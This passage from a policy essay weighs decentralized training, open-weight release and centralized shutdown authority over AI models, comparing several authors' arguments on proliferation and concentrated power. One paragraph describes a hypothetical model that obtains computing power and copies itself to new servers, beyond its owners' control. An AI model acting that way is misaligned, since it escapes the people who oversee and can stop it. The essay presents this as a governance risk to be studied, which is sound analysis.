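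Shared governance is a better reason. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety training, whereas many participants in Long's network would have to agree before anyone could change the model. If the weights do stay split, this is a substantial advantage over open release. However, the same rule could delay repairs, since the participants would also have to agree on how to remove a backdoor. Long also acknowledges that owners with more computing power would have more influence.

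Long also expects wider access and cooperation to weaken the race between AI companies. If contributors together have more computing power than any single company, companies gain less by competing and more by joining. To show that payment can attract that much hardware, Long cites Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. By comparison, the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts.

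But mining hardware can't train language models, and the largest training runs over the internet have been far smaller than those of the leading companies. Networks that far behind give companies little reason to stop racing one another. Even if the networks caught up, rival networks might race too.

Wider access makes misuse harder to prevent, and Long says little about this. 日本時事新聞 reports that after OpenAI releases a model, the company looks across accounts for people who use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In Long's network, people can transfer credentials, and nobody could ban a dangerous user unless the owners appointed someone to do it. Long makes a good case that such a network would be hard to stop, but a weaker one that it would lower the overall risk.

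### Open-weight models and the machines they need

Kryś and colleagues accept that releasing a model's weights makes it harder to shut down, but they think officials could still intervene at the large data centers needed to run a powerful model at scale. If thousands of peers ran the model together on their own machines, there would be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

Peer-to-peer operation is possible but has been slow. Long reports that Petals, a project for running models on volunteers' machines, produced up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is a few words a second, which is fast enough for a conversation but a serious handicap for agents that have to produce millions of tokens.

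Barnett is much less confident that governments can use hardware to control released models. Because a leading model needs only a few chips to run, Barnett thinks it could become "effectively impossible" to stop people from running a dangerous one after its release. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A server with eight B200 chips, the minimum for joining the Covenant run, has about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Covenant-72B needs only about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on one of those chips.

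The two views are compatible because Kryś and colleagues are right about uses that need many copies of a model, and Barnett is right about uses that need few. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Someone who wanted to run that many agents on an open-weight model would probably have to rent a large cluster, and the cluster's owner could cut off their access. But someone who wanted advice on making a weapon might need only one copy and a lot of time.

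This also complicates the idea that a peer-to-peer network is harder to shut down than an open-weight model. In case E, each owner has a complete copy, so a government that stopped 99 percent of owners would leave the other 1 percent with a fully working model. Removing that many machines from a network with split weights would probably leave nobody with a working model. The split-weight network is therefore easier to eliminate completely, although open-weight models are easier to stop at large scale.

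Being unable to recall open-weight models may be tolerable for now. Barnett does not consider existing AI systems catastrophically dangerous, and the plan in the paper would let people keep running them. Kryś and colleagues recommend asking how much risk a decentralized model adds to what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if such models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defenses. Both views imply that deciding whether to release a more dangerous model matters far more than any later attempt to withdraw it.

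Even a model that its developer never released could be hard to get rid of. Training creates copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. This problem also arises in case A, so a company that can stop a model within seconds may still be unable to prove it has given the model up.

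Future models might also be able to obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers without help. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a model, including shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail. If a model spread this way, the number of owners would matter much less, because the model could be using machines without their owners' consent.

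### One powerful holder or many

Fears about shutdown are partly fears that too many people will have dangerous abilities. Long's strongest argument for decentralized training is about the opposite danger, that too few companies will hold power. If most students learn from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, Long argues, those companies will shape how students see the world, including whether they think it is bad for a few companies to dominate a market. Smaller countries would have to use models designed abroad and regulated by governments their citizens did not elect. Kryś and colleagues similarly suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and nations from losing economic and political power.

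Barnett makes the strongest recent case against spreading dangerous abilities, but also provides evidence that supports the fear of concentrated power. AI companies are likely to grow more influential and lobby against restrictions, and they may use their own models to persuade the public. Barnett cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Being able to shut a model down centrally doesn't protect against this, because the company that profits from the model also decides whether to stop it. A government may be able to force the company to stop it, but that concentrates power in the government instead.

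Barnett's case against proliferation rests on the difficulty of reversing it. The paper rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the influence of AI companies as reversible. If that is right, it is better to err on the side of limiting how many actors have dangerous models. But the ratings cover only whether governments could still restrain AI development, not how hard it would be to remove a company or government that had used powerful AI to entrench itself. Removing one might also be almost impossible.

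Van Steen and Tanenbaum's observation that a single point of failure can be easier to manage and protect is a more practical argument for concentration. OpenAI can test Control Room, guard it and decide what happens if it fails. Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" for much the same reason. The textbook's argument holds only if the people managing the single point are trying to protect everyone else, so it applies well to accidents and outside attackers but not to an owner who abuses the system.

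The balance between the two dangers depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm. Suppose each holder of a model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of using it to start an epidemic. With one holder, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. With 1,000 independent holders, it is 63 percent, because one bad holder is enough. Other harms, such as propaganda or control of a market, depend on an advantage over everyone else, and giving 1,000 people the same model would reduce that advantage. Deciding which abilities to spread therefore makes more sense than arguing for or against decentralizing AI as a whole.

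Barnett suggests a partial compromise: limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use chips in large data centers over the internet. Many people could then use AI while the hardware stayed easy to monitor. This would spread access but not control, since the owners of the data centers could still refuse service. Long's network would spread both, but it would also make the model harder to stop.

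Parties that don't run a model can also have the power to stop it. A company could keep its weights and machines but give a regulator and an independent auditor each the authority to halt a job, and require all three to agree before restarting it. No single party could then keep a dangerous model running against the others' wishes. The company could still refuse to cooperate, so the arrangement would need inspections and legal force, and the regulator or auditor could abuse their power by halting useful work. But it would divide authority without giving anyone else a copy of the model.

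### Several sites under one firm

Spreading one firm's training of a model across several sites relieves neither worry, because the firm still decides what to train, who may use the model and whether to stop it. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to strengthen the leading companies, because it lets them keep growing when no single site can get enough electricity.

Training a model across a firm's own data centers doesn't make dangerous abilities safer to hold. The firm may remain the only party with the weights, but it has to guard copies of them in more places. Barnett also notes that leading companies continue to publish research on efficient distributed training. Smaller groups can use those methods, so a company's work on linking its own data centers may eventually help many others train powerful models.

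The firm can still halt the work at every site with one command, because a system like Control Room depends on who controls the software, not where the chips are. Location matters more if the firm refuses to stop, because a government would then have to cut the power at several sites, some possibly in other countries. A training system built to survive the loss of a site could keep running until officials reached the rest.
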